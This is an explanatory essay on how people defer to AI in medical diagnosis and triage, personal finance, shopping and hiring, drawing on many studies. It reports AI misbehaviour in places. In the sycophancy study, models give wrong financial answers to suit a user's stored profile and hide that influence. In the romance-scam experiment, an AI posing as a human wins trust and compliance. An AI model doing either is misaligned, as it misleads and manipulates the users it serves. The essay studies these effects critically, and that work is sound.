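Telling doctors to trust AI less would have helped the physicians in Qazi's study but not those in Goh's. Both groups needed to know when to trust it, and this matters more as models improve. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview, now an old model, matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage and other tasks.

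A doctor may not be able to learn from her own patients when to trust an AI system. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees the alerts one patient at a time can't easily work out these rates, especially the share of cases the model misses.

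### Experience helps, but not enough

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), shows how far experience protects doctors. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard BI-RADS categories, which doctors use to decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

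| Radiologists | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the system suggested the right category, but when it suggested the wrong one, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to choose correctly. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. Higher categories generally mean greater suspicion of cancer, so these mistakes tend to cause unnecessary tests and worry.

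The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the table can't show how many of these mistakes the system caused. The beginners' drop from 79.7% to 19.8% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The system also made errors far more often than systems in clinical use do, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39% with the prompts, compared with 71% without them. Such misses are omission errors, like those in Skitka's flight simulator. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic.

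In real breast cancer screening, AI has done more good than harm so far. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had been missing many cancers because they trusted the AI, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial didn't measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

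Some radiologists in the trial may still have missed cancers that they would have caught alone, even though AI-supported screening found more cancers overall.

### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

Doctors who are used to working with an AI may do worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopies in late 2021. The system highlights possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help.

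A study summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

There are several reasons to doubt that the study is evidence of "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", which is how *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) presents it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, counting those done with it (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*). The extra work may have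 left doctors more hurried or tired. Zhou adds that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which affects how many they find.

The doctors also showed no sign of missing more of the most dangerous growths. They found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after, and cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be very reassuring. The study didn't count sessile serrated lesions, which look different from ordinary adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues say any decline could be larger for those.

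Osmani also doubted that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, which would fit another study, cited by Zhou, in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when they had AI assistance. If so, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma but had stopped searching as thoroughly, and they should recover much faster than if they had forgotten what to look for.

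Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable version of this idea in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study. They think doctors may spend less effort on spotting growths because the AI does it, and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. This would be a sensible division of labour while the AI is on, but Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure whether the doctors did these other tasks better.

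Two other studies found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
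|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's results afterwards differed from those before by more than chance could explain.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. It's also possible that the experienced Norwegians never came to depend on the AI, since it hadn't helped them find more polyps.

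The two results are also partly compatible, because their ranges of uncertainty overlap. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of up to about five points, and the Polish estimate with a fall as small as 1.6 points. A real decline of three points would fit both, although the two studies counted different things.

The timing explanation fits the other study less well. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Doctors there apparently switched between the two kinds of room, much as the Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, but detection without AI didn't decline. But doctors can improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

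In reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. They also raised the possibility that trials comparing doctors' examinations with and without AI exaggerate its benefit, because doctors who have got used to AI may do worse without it. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. She thinks it is hard to argue that getting used to AI explains this difference without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used it before.

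Suppose both effects are real, so that AI adds eight percentage points to detection when it is on and takes away six when it is off. If s is the share of examinations with AI, total detection rises when

8s > 6(1 − s)

So s must be more than 6/14, or about 43%. A hospital with AI in every room would gain overall even if its doctors became worse at working without it, but a hospital with AI in only one room could lose overall.

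In a survey reported by Lenharo, 77% of American physicians feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted by Tanner, once had a similar fear that colleagues trained on keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

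Chehade's example suggests that a lost skill matters less once the new tool can handle its own failures. But when colonoscopy AI misses a growth, it can't correct the error, and only the doctor might notice. Hospitals also have to plan for computer failures and cyberattacks that leave everyone without the AI.

### Do patients simply believe the chatbot?

Patients have less medical knowledge than doctors, but the largest experiment on whether they accept whatever a chatbot tells them points to a more complicated problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked.

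The participants lived in Britain, and most had no medical training. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), each scenario described the symptoms, medical history and lifestyle of a patient the participants had to imagine being. Doctors helped write ten of the scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening brain haemorrhage (Reuters, 2026). Participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as seeing a doctor or going to urgent care.

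| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenarios directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

On both measures, people using the models did no better than people using their own choice of source.

This is evidence against the simplest kind of over-reliance, in which people type in the whole scenario and copy the model's answer. If everyone had done that, about 95% of them would have identified a relevant condition. The actual share was at least 60 percentage points lower, so correct answers the model could give were often lost before participants gave their own.

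The researchers describe the problem in different ways. Their press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* by Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), attributes the problem to the models' "tendency to provide inaccurate and inconsistent information". Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, emphasized the users more: "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it" (Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

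Patients could be relying on chatbots both too much and too little, because a conversation can fail at more than one point. Suppose a woman with a brain haemorrhage tells a chatbot that she has a terrible headache but not that it came on within seconds. The chatbot suggests a migraine, and she goes to bed. The answer is reasonable given what she said, but she over-relies on it. Another woman describes everything, gets a list that includes a haemorrhage, and picks migraine because it sounds more likely. She reaches the same wrong conclusion by relying on the chatbot too little. The overall scores can't distinguish these two patients, so the experiment is only partial evidence against over-reliance.

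The models were worse at judging what a patient should do than at naming her illness, yet a patient can often manage without the name as long as she knows how urgently she needs help. On their own, the models chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, so people who always followed them would have been wrong about 44% of the time. The gap between the models and their users was also much smaller here, about 12 points.

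Participants in the experiment weren't ill. A real patient can notice her pain getting worse and has more reason to keep asking questions, but she may also be frightened or confused. Most people in the UK AI Security Institute's experiment did say they had followed the AI's advice, but that advice didn't necessarily require a diagnosis, which makes it easier to get and to follow.

### Would newer models do better?

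Newer models know more medicine than the three older ones in Bean and colleagues' experiment, but better exam scores alone wouldn't fix the problem, because a lack of medical knowledge wasn't the main obstacle to naming a condition. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted how real people would fare, and they recommend testing assistants on human users before release.

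*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* illustrates how simulated patients can be easier for models than real ones. In the study, six models received 1,273 exam cases, either all at once or through a conversation with a simulated patient. Each model's accuracy in ordinary conversations was within six points of its accuracy when it received the whole case at once, and fell markedly only when the simulated patient reasoned in a biased way. Real participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment did far worse than the models alone, even though no one had told them to be biased.

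A newer model could help by asking for whatever the patient has left out. Only an experiment with people can show whether they would answer well and then act on the result.

### Assistants connected to medical records

An assistant can also get missing information from a user's medical records. ChatGPT Health, a version of OpenAI's assistant, lets users connect their records. If a woman asks about a headache but forgets to mention that she takes blood thinners, the assistant may be able to find this in her records.

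Early test results are mixed at best. iatroX's *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than patients needed in about half of emergencies. It also sometimes failed to activate its safeguards for people at risk of suicide. iatroX makes an AI tool for clinicians, so it has an interest in how ChatGPT Health compares, but the study was independent of OpenAI.

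OpenAI objected that the test used single messages, while ChatGPT Health is designed for conversations in which it can ask follow-up questions. That is a fair reason not to treat 52% as the rate for real users, who might do better. But they might also do worse, because the models' advantage disappeared in Bean and colleagues' experiment even though participants could have a conversation.

Medical records could also lead an assistant to make new mistakes. Like ChatGPT's saved memories, a medical record can make a passing problem look permanent, and it may contain mistaken diagnoses. Suppose a man's record mentions anxiety from ten years ago and he asks about tightness in his chest. An assistant that gives the old diagnosis too much weight might tell him to try breathing exercises when he needs an ambulance.

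He might also be more likely to believe this advice if it mentioned his age, medication and last blood test, even if none of those details were relevant to his chest pain. A good test would compare how often patients follow right and wrong advice when the AI has access to their records and when it doesn't, and would include some records with outdated entries.

### What if there is no doctor to ask?

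The harm from bad advice depends on what the patient would have done without it. The same assistant could save lives in a remote village, where few people would otherwise seek urgent help, but lead to deaths near a hospital, where most people would have gone anyway. Suppose 100 people have a medical emergency and all follow an assistant that misses 52% of emergencies. If none of them would otherwise have sought urgent help, 48 now do. But if all of them would have gone to hospital, the assistant wrongly tells 52 of them that they can wait.

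This makes the case for AI health advice strongest where doctors are scarce, but that case assumes people would otherwise get no advice. Someone who can use a chatbot can usually search the internet too, and Bean and colleagues found that chatbots had no advantage over people's usual sources. Their participants were in Britain, where the National Health Service publishes reliable advice in plain English. A chatbot may offer more to people who can't find such advice in their own language, or who read poorly and need to ask what a word means.

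False alarms also do more harm where care is far away. An unnecessary clinic visit may waste an afternoon for someone in a city, but it could cost a farm worker who lives a day's journey away several days' wages. She may then be slower to go the next time an assistant tells her to.

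## What happens when people rely on AI for money decisions?

Most people would probably be better off following an AI assistant's advice on saving and investing, mainly because so many save too little on their own. About half of American and British adults say they have used language models for financial guidance. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who followed AI advice every year of their adult lives.

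First, 1,000 American adults each wrote three messages to an AI adviser, describing their finances, asking how much to spend and asking how to invest. These messages were then used in a simulation of 1,000 people who start at age 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. For each simulated year, GPT-5.2 answers messages from a real person of similar age, income and job status, with the figures changed to match the simulated person's. A smaller model turns the reply into dollar amounts. The simulation then adds random events, such as a pay rise, a layoff or a stock market crash, and moves on to the next year.

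In one example, a 26-year-old earning $68,810 wants to go out more without sacrificing her savings. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account named "FUN". The smaller model translates this advice into spending $44,378 that year and putting $12,445 into stock funds and $5,400 into bonds.

Nearly all of the simulated people owned stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by age 30. They typically retired with over $1 million. Of the real people who wrote the messages, a third owned no stocks, and more than 20% of every age group had less than $10,000.

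That comparison makes the advice look too good, because the simulated people follow it perfectly for decades and can't borrow, while "debt" was one of the most prominent words in the real people's messages. When the researchers applied a single year's advice to the real people's finances, the share owning stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The study also assumes that people follow the advice, without testing whether they would.

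### Job loss, rebalancing and retirement

The advice was worse at adapting to changes. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half. GPT-5.2 had them cut their spending by about as much, even though they had savings for this purpose. In the benchmark economic model, spending barely fell.

GPT-5.2 also rarely told people to rebalance their investments. Suppose someone has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds, and the stocks rise by 50%. Stocks now make up 69% of her money instead of 60%, so she is taking more risk than she chose. Rebalancing means selling some stocks to get back to 60%. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and left their existing investments alone. Real households let their portfolios drift too, but only about half as much.

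Over 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of a person's savings, in line with a popular rule of thumb. This becomes too cautious as people age. An 80-year-old whose savings earn 3% a year after inflation and have to last ten more years can withdraw about 11.7% a year, so at 4% she spends about a third of what she could afford. Some caution makes sense because nobody knows when they will die, but withdrawals in the benchmark model were almost never this low.

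Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 may set high savings targets because people usually fall short of them. If so, the advice suits people who follow it only partly, and someone who follows it exactly will save too much.

### How much does the wording matter?

The researchers also wrote a more detailed prompt of their own, which listed the person's finances, stated assumptions about taxes and investment returns, and told the model to act as a professional adviser. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss and retirees used more of their savings, but the model still didn't rebalance.

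Few people write like that. Vereckey writes in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that a typical message might ask where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. To see how much differences in people's messages matter, the researchers reran the simulation using messages from one group at a time, keeping jobs, pay and market returns the same.

| Messages written by | Compared with | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
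|---|---|---|---|
| People who missed a financial literacy question | People who got them all right | $46,000 lower | Less in stocks |
| People who hadn't used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 lower | Less saving |
| Women | Men | $60,000 lower | Less in stocks |

The people who knew least about finance, and so had the most reason to defer, got advice that left them with less money on average. This doesn't necessarily mean the advice was worse, because stocks are riskier and a cautious person may reasonably want fewer of them.

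Some of the gender difference comes from the model. When the researchers added "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" to the same message, GPT-5.2 recommended putting about half a percentage point less in diversified stock funds that year. It recommended about one point less for messages written by women than for those written by men, whichever label they carried. The label accounts for about a third of the combined gap. Vereckey applies this split to the difference in wealth at 60, which the experiment didn't measure.

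A reply can also vary a lot by chance. When the researchers sent the same message five times, the recommended share in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, much larger than the effect of gender. A user who asks only once can't see this random variation or a small bias in one direction. Over a lifetime of advice, the random differences tend to cancel out, but the bias adds up.

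### Reading the summary instead of the reviews

People also rely on AI to tell them what others think of a product. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which 70 people read about products such as headsets and radios. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading an AI's summary of a review, and in 52% after reading the original review. The study's paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), reports this as 32% more likely, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes summary readers about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

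This doesn't mean that AI summaries generally raise sales by nearly that much, because the study deliberately used summaries that had drastically changed a review's tone, for example from negative to positive. Such changes were rare. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, found that only 1–2% of summaries of 1,000 Amazon reviews turned a negative review positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which might make people less keen to buy.

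A summary can also change a review's tone without distorting it. In one of the paper's examples, a customer praises a tablet's apps and weight, complains about its storage, and says she is returning it. A model rated her review as neutral and the AI's summary as negative, but the summary arguably conveys her opinion more clearly.

The experiment shows that when a summary gets the tone wrong, readers tend to accept that tone. They can't easily catch the error, because the summary doesn't show what it left out. A shopper who misses a battery complaint this way has made an omission error.

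### When the user's own opinion is the problem

An assistant can also give bad financial answers because it adapts to what the user already thinks. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about companies' financial reports. The researchers all work for Writer, which sells AI to businesses. For each question, they invented a user profile with beliefs or preferences that pointed to a wrong answer, and put it either directly in the prompt or in the result of a simulated memory lookup. In other tests, the user disagreed with the model and suggested a wrong answer.

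| Correct answers | No user information | User suggests a wrong answer | Profile in the prompt | Profile from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 39% |

GPT-5.2 fully resisted open disagreement but got far more questions wrong when the same kind of pressure came from a user profile. This fits the earlier finding that stored beliefs can bias a model's answers. Models may check a challenge as a claim but treat a profile as instructions about what the user wants.

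The models' answers often didn't mention the profile's influence. When GPT-5.2 gave a wrong answer after a memory lookup, the answer didn't mention the user's preferences 90% of the time. This omission matters because following a preference can be reasonable, as long as it is disclosed. An analyst who always leaves leases out of a company's debt may want her assistant to do the same, but her colleagues need to know that it did.

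When another model removed biased information from the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 49% to 67% and Gemini's from 24% to 61%. The researchers designed every profile to mislead, so the results show how vulnerable the models are but not how often real profiles cause mistakes. On a second, harder set of tasks, including a profile in the prompt didn't reduce Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy.

### What can a week of conversation do?

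In a romance-baiting scam, criminals build a relationship with someone online, then persuade them to put money into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI could win people's trust as well as a person could. For seven days, 22 volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners. They thought both partners were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

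On average, the volunteers trusted the AI more than they trusted the human partners, and 46% did what the AI asked, compared with 18% when a human asked. One volunteer described the AI partner as "a very good listener". The researchers told the volunteers the truth afterwards and let them delete their data.

The result for trust is stronger than the result for compliance. Of the 22 people, ten (46%) complied with the AI and four (18%) complied with the human. If those four also complied with the AI, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would arise about 18% of the time. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have wanted one more than the other.

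The volunteers didn't know they were talking to an AI, so they weren't deferring to one. Installing a free app is also much easier than handing over savings. But the experiment suggests that an AI can earn trust through attentive conversation, without showing any expertise. People who know they are talking to an AI might be more careful, although people in the DeepMind study also felt closer to their AI after only five days.

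### Advertising next to the advice

A company can profit from its assistant's influence over users' spending. Choukhmane and colleagues cite evidence that human financial advisers also have conflicts of interest. GPT-5.2 named Vanguard's investment products in 7% of its replies, usually when the user hadn't mentioned them. De Silva thinks such recommendations are reasonable, but he told Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, that "there may be an incentive to get people to buy certain products".

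OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, labelled ads can appear below answers on the Free and Go plans, but not on more expensive plans. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see users' chats or memories. But if ad personalisation and memory are on, its ad system can use past chats and memories to choose which ad to show, though users can turn this off.

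OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) allow, case by case, approved American companies to advertise products such as credit cards, mortgages, personal loans and investment services. The policies ban ads for debt settlement and credit repair, and don't allow any ads in conversations that reveal serious financial hardship.

These rules prevent the worst case, in which someone about to lose her home sees an ad for a loan, but they still allow subtler influence. A man who asks how to pay for a new kitchen might get a balanced answer with a loan ad underneath. Even if the ad has no effect on the answer, he may trust the lender more because its ad appears beside advice he trusts or seems to suit his circumstances. OpenAI says that an ad isn't an endorsement, but a reader in a hurry may miss the distinction.

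### Agents that buy things

Some assistants can now buy things as well as recommend them. Meta launched Muse in September, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that Meta promised to keep conversations with Muse away from advertising. But Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*.

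Such a fee could create a conflict of interest even without ads. Suppose one shop sells a suitcase for $100 and pays no fee, while another sells it for $105 and pays 10%. The agent's owner earns $10.50 if the customer buys from the second shop and overpays by $5. If every shop paid the same percentage, the owner would have no reason to favour one shop over another, but it would still earn more when people bought more expensive things and nothing when they decided not to buy.

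Meta and OpenAI both currently require the user to approve each purchase. Meta's Muse requires approval even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which the company released in November to American subscribers on its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase requires a security check. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) says that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan.

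Asking the user to approve a purchase should catch obvious commission errors, such as the wrong size or three suitcases instead of one. It is much less useful against omission errors, because the checkout screen doesn't show a cheaper suitcase that the agent never mentioned. The user would find it only by doing the shopping herself, which is seldom worth the time if the agent usually chooses well.

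A sensible user may never notice a small bias in what her AI agent buys. If the bias cost each of 10 million users $2 a month, it would cost them $240 million a year in total.

Most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026). Yet Muse had more than 10 million users within about six weeks, though not all of them will have used it to shop. Steele reports that OpenAI expects people to delegate more of their purchases over time. If users start approving a monthly budget instead of each purchase, they will lose the chance to spot an unwanted purchase, such as the three suitcases, before paying for it.

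## How does deference to AI affect hiring and careers?

People who screen job applicants with an AI's help tend to adopt its racial preferences, whichever group it favours. This weakens human review as a safeguard, because the review protects applicants only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the AI. In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject anyone without human review, according to the University of Washington (2025).

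### Screening applicants with a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 Americans recruited online chose candidates for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were men with about equally good work histories. Two were white and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, which their names and club memberships indicated. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which someone picked him. In every remaining round, the participant had therefore picked two candidates from one group and one from the other.

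Participants first chose candidates without help. In the next three rounds, they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI's. One set was neutral. A severely biased set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased set either favored white candidates as often as three real language models had when ranking résumés, or reversed that preference.

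The table shows how often the AI favoured white candidates and the estimated chance that people picked mostly white candidates.

| AI's recommendations | High-paid jobs: AI | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 49% | not applicable | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
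| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People resisted severe bias a little, but their response to moderate bias was statistically indistinguishable from copying it. Severe bias towards white candidates in high-paid jobs changed about 41 choices in every 100, fewer than the 90% figure might suggest, because about half of the participants would have picked mostly white candidates anyway.

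Participants lost nothing by following the AI, since the candidates were equally good. Someone who can't choose between four candidates in four minutes may reasonably follow a recommendation. So the experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because an AI told them to. But close calls are common in hiring, and if people follow an AI that favors the same group in most of them, the overall result is discriminatory even though each choice looks defensible. Participants had little chance of noticing such a pattern, because each saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations.

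Doubting the AI didn't fully protect people from its bias. In an exploratory analysis, participants who called the recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when a severely biased AI followed a common stereotype, for example by favouring white candidates for high-paid jobs. When the AI went against the stereotype, their choices moved by about 49 percentage points. They may have recognised only the kind of bias they expected.

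In half of the experiment's conditions, participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, white faces share a key with high-status words. Employers often use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test shifted choices by about 13% against the usual stereotypes. The university's summary describes this as a 13% drop in bias, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The test's effect differed between high-paid and low-paid jobs by more than chance would explain, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift also wasn't specific to rounds with a biased AI, so the test may have changed whom people favoured without making them less deferential.

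### Do recruiters try less when the AI is better?

Unlike that experiment, Dell'Acqua's earlier study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, used professional recruiters, 181 of them. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, judging candidates only on their mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua could check each judgement against a real score. He randomly gave recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which kind they had.

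Recruiters with better AI judged candidates less accurately than those with weaker AI. They also spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to select the candidates the AI recommended.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which careful reading takes effort but always gives the right answer. Suppose the effort is worthwhile for a recruiter only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. If her AI is right 80% of the time, she reads carefully and gets every case right. If the AI is right 95% of the time, she is better off copying it, but her accuracy falls to 95% and her employer gets worse decisions than with the less accurate AI.

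Giving recruiters a deliberately weaker AI makes sense only while their own careful reading is more accurate than the stronger AI. If careful reading were right only 92% of the time and the stronger AI 95%, a recruiter who stopped reading carefully and deferred to the stronger AI would become more accurate.

Some mistakes in the experiment came from relying on the AI too little rather than from laziness, since a recruiter who copied the perfect AI would have made none. Experienced recruiters improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua says that thinking for themselves hurt their performance when the AI was perfect.

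People sometimes retell Dell'Acqua's experiment as a warning against using good AI at all. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) quotes a popular book's claim that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with "low-quality AI or no AI at all". In his summary of the results, Dell'Acqua claims only that they did worse than recruiters with lower-quality AI.

### How biased are recruiters without AI?

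In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people without AI showed no clear racial preference, so a biased AI could only make things worse, but real employers are less fair. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises decades of research in which researchers sent employers matching applications under different names. A review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. In one American experiment with over 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

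An imperfect AI could therefore make hiring fairer if it were less biased than the recruiters who follow it. Wilson's participants may have shown less bias than usual because they knew they were in a study, or because they saw four equally good candidates side by side. Either would make the AI look worse by comparison than it would in a real office.

The direction of an AI's bias is also hard to predict. Some studies cited by Keita and colleagues found that models favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones, while another found higher scores for women and lower scores for Black men. In a further study, adding realistic details about the employer produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer would have to test its tool on its own vacancies to find out which candidates it favours.

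Testing for gender and ethnic bias is easier with software than with recruiters, who would notice if they were given a second version of the same résumé. Keita and colleagues gave models 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, changing the signs of gender and ethnicity but not the qualifications.

But a shared tool can also lead every employer to reject the same person. Suppose someone applies to 20 employers and has a 10% chance of an interview with each. If the employers decide independently, she has an 88% chance of at least one interview. If all 20 follow the same tool and it gives the same result each time, her chance is 10%. Real employers set different requirements, so her actual chance lies somewhere between the two.

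Employers deciding whether to adopt such tools shouldn't rely on a chatbot's opinion, because the models tested in *BiasLab* (2026) all favoured AI-assisted hiring.

### Who is responsible for an automated rejection?

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening features and was rejected every time. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Mobley and three other named applicants are suing the company in a federal court in San Francisco, alleging discrimination by race, age, disability and sex. The court hasn't yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

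*The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes how a court has decided some questions about responsibility in a lawsuit by job applicants against Workday. In July 2024, the court let the applicants sue Workday as an agent of the employers that use its tools. It contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program, which plays no part in the decision when an employer sorts applicants by birth date and drops everyone over 40. According to the applicants, Workday's tools reject some candidates and recommend others, as a recruiter otherwise would.

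In May 2025, the court let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), and courts examine such claims more closely once both sides have gathered evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined. In July 2026, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring "disparate impact" claims under the federal age law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). Such a claim alleges that a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

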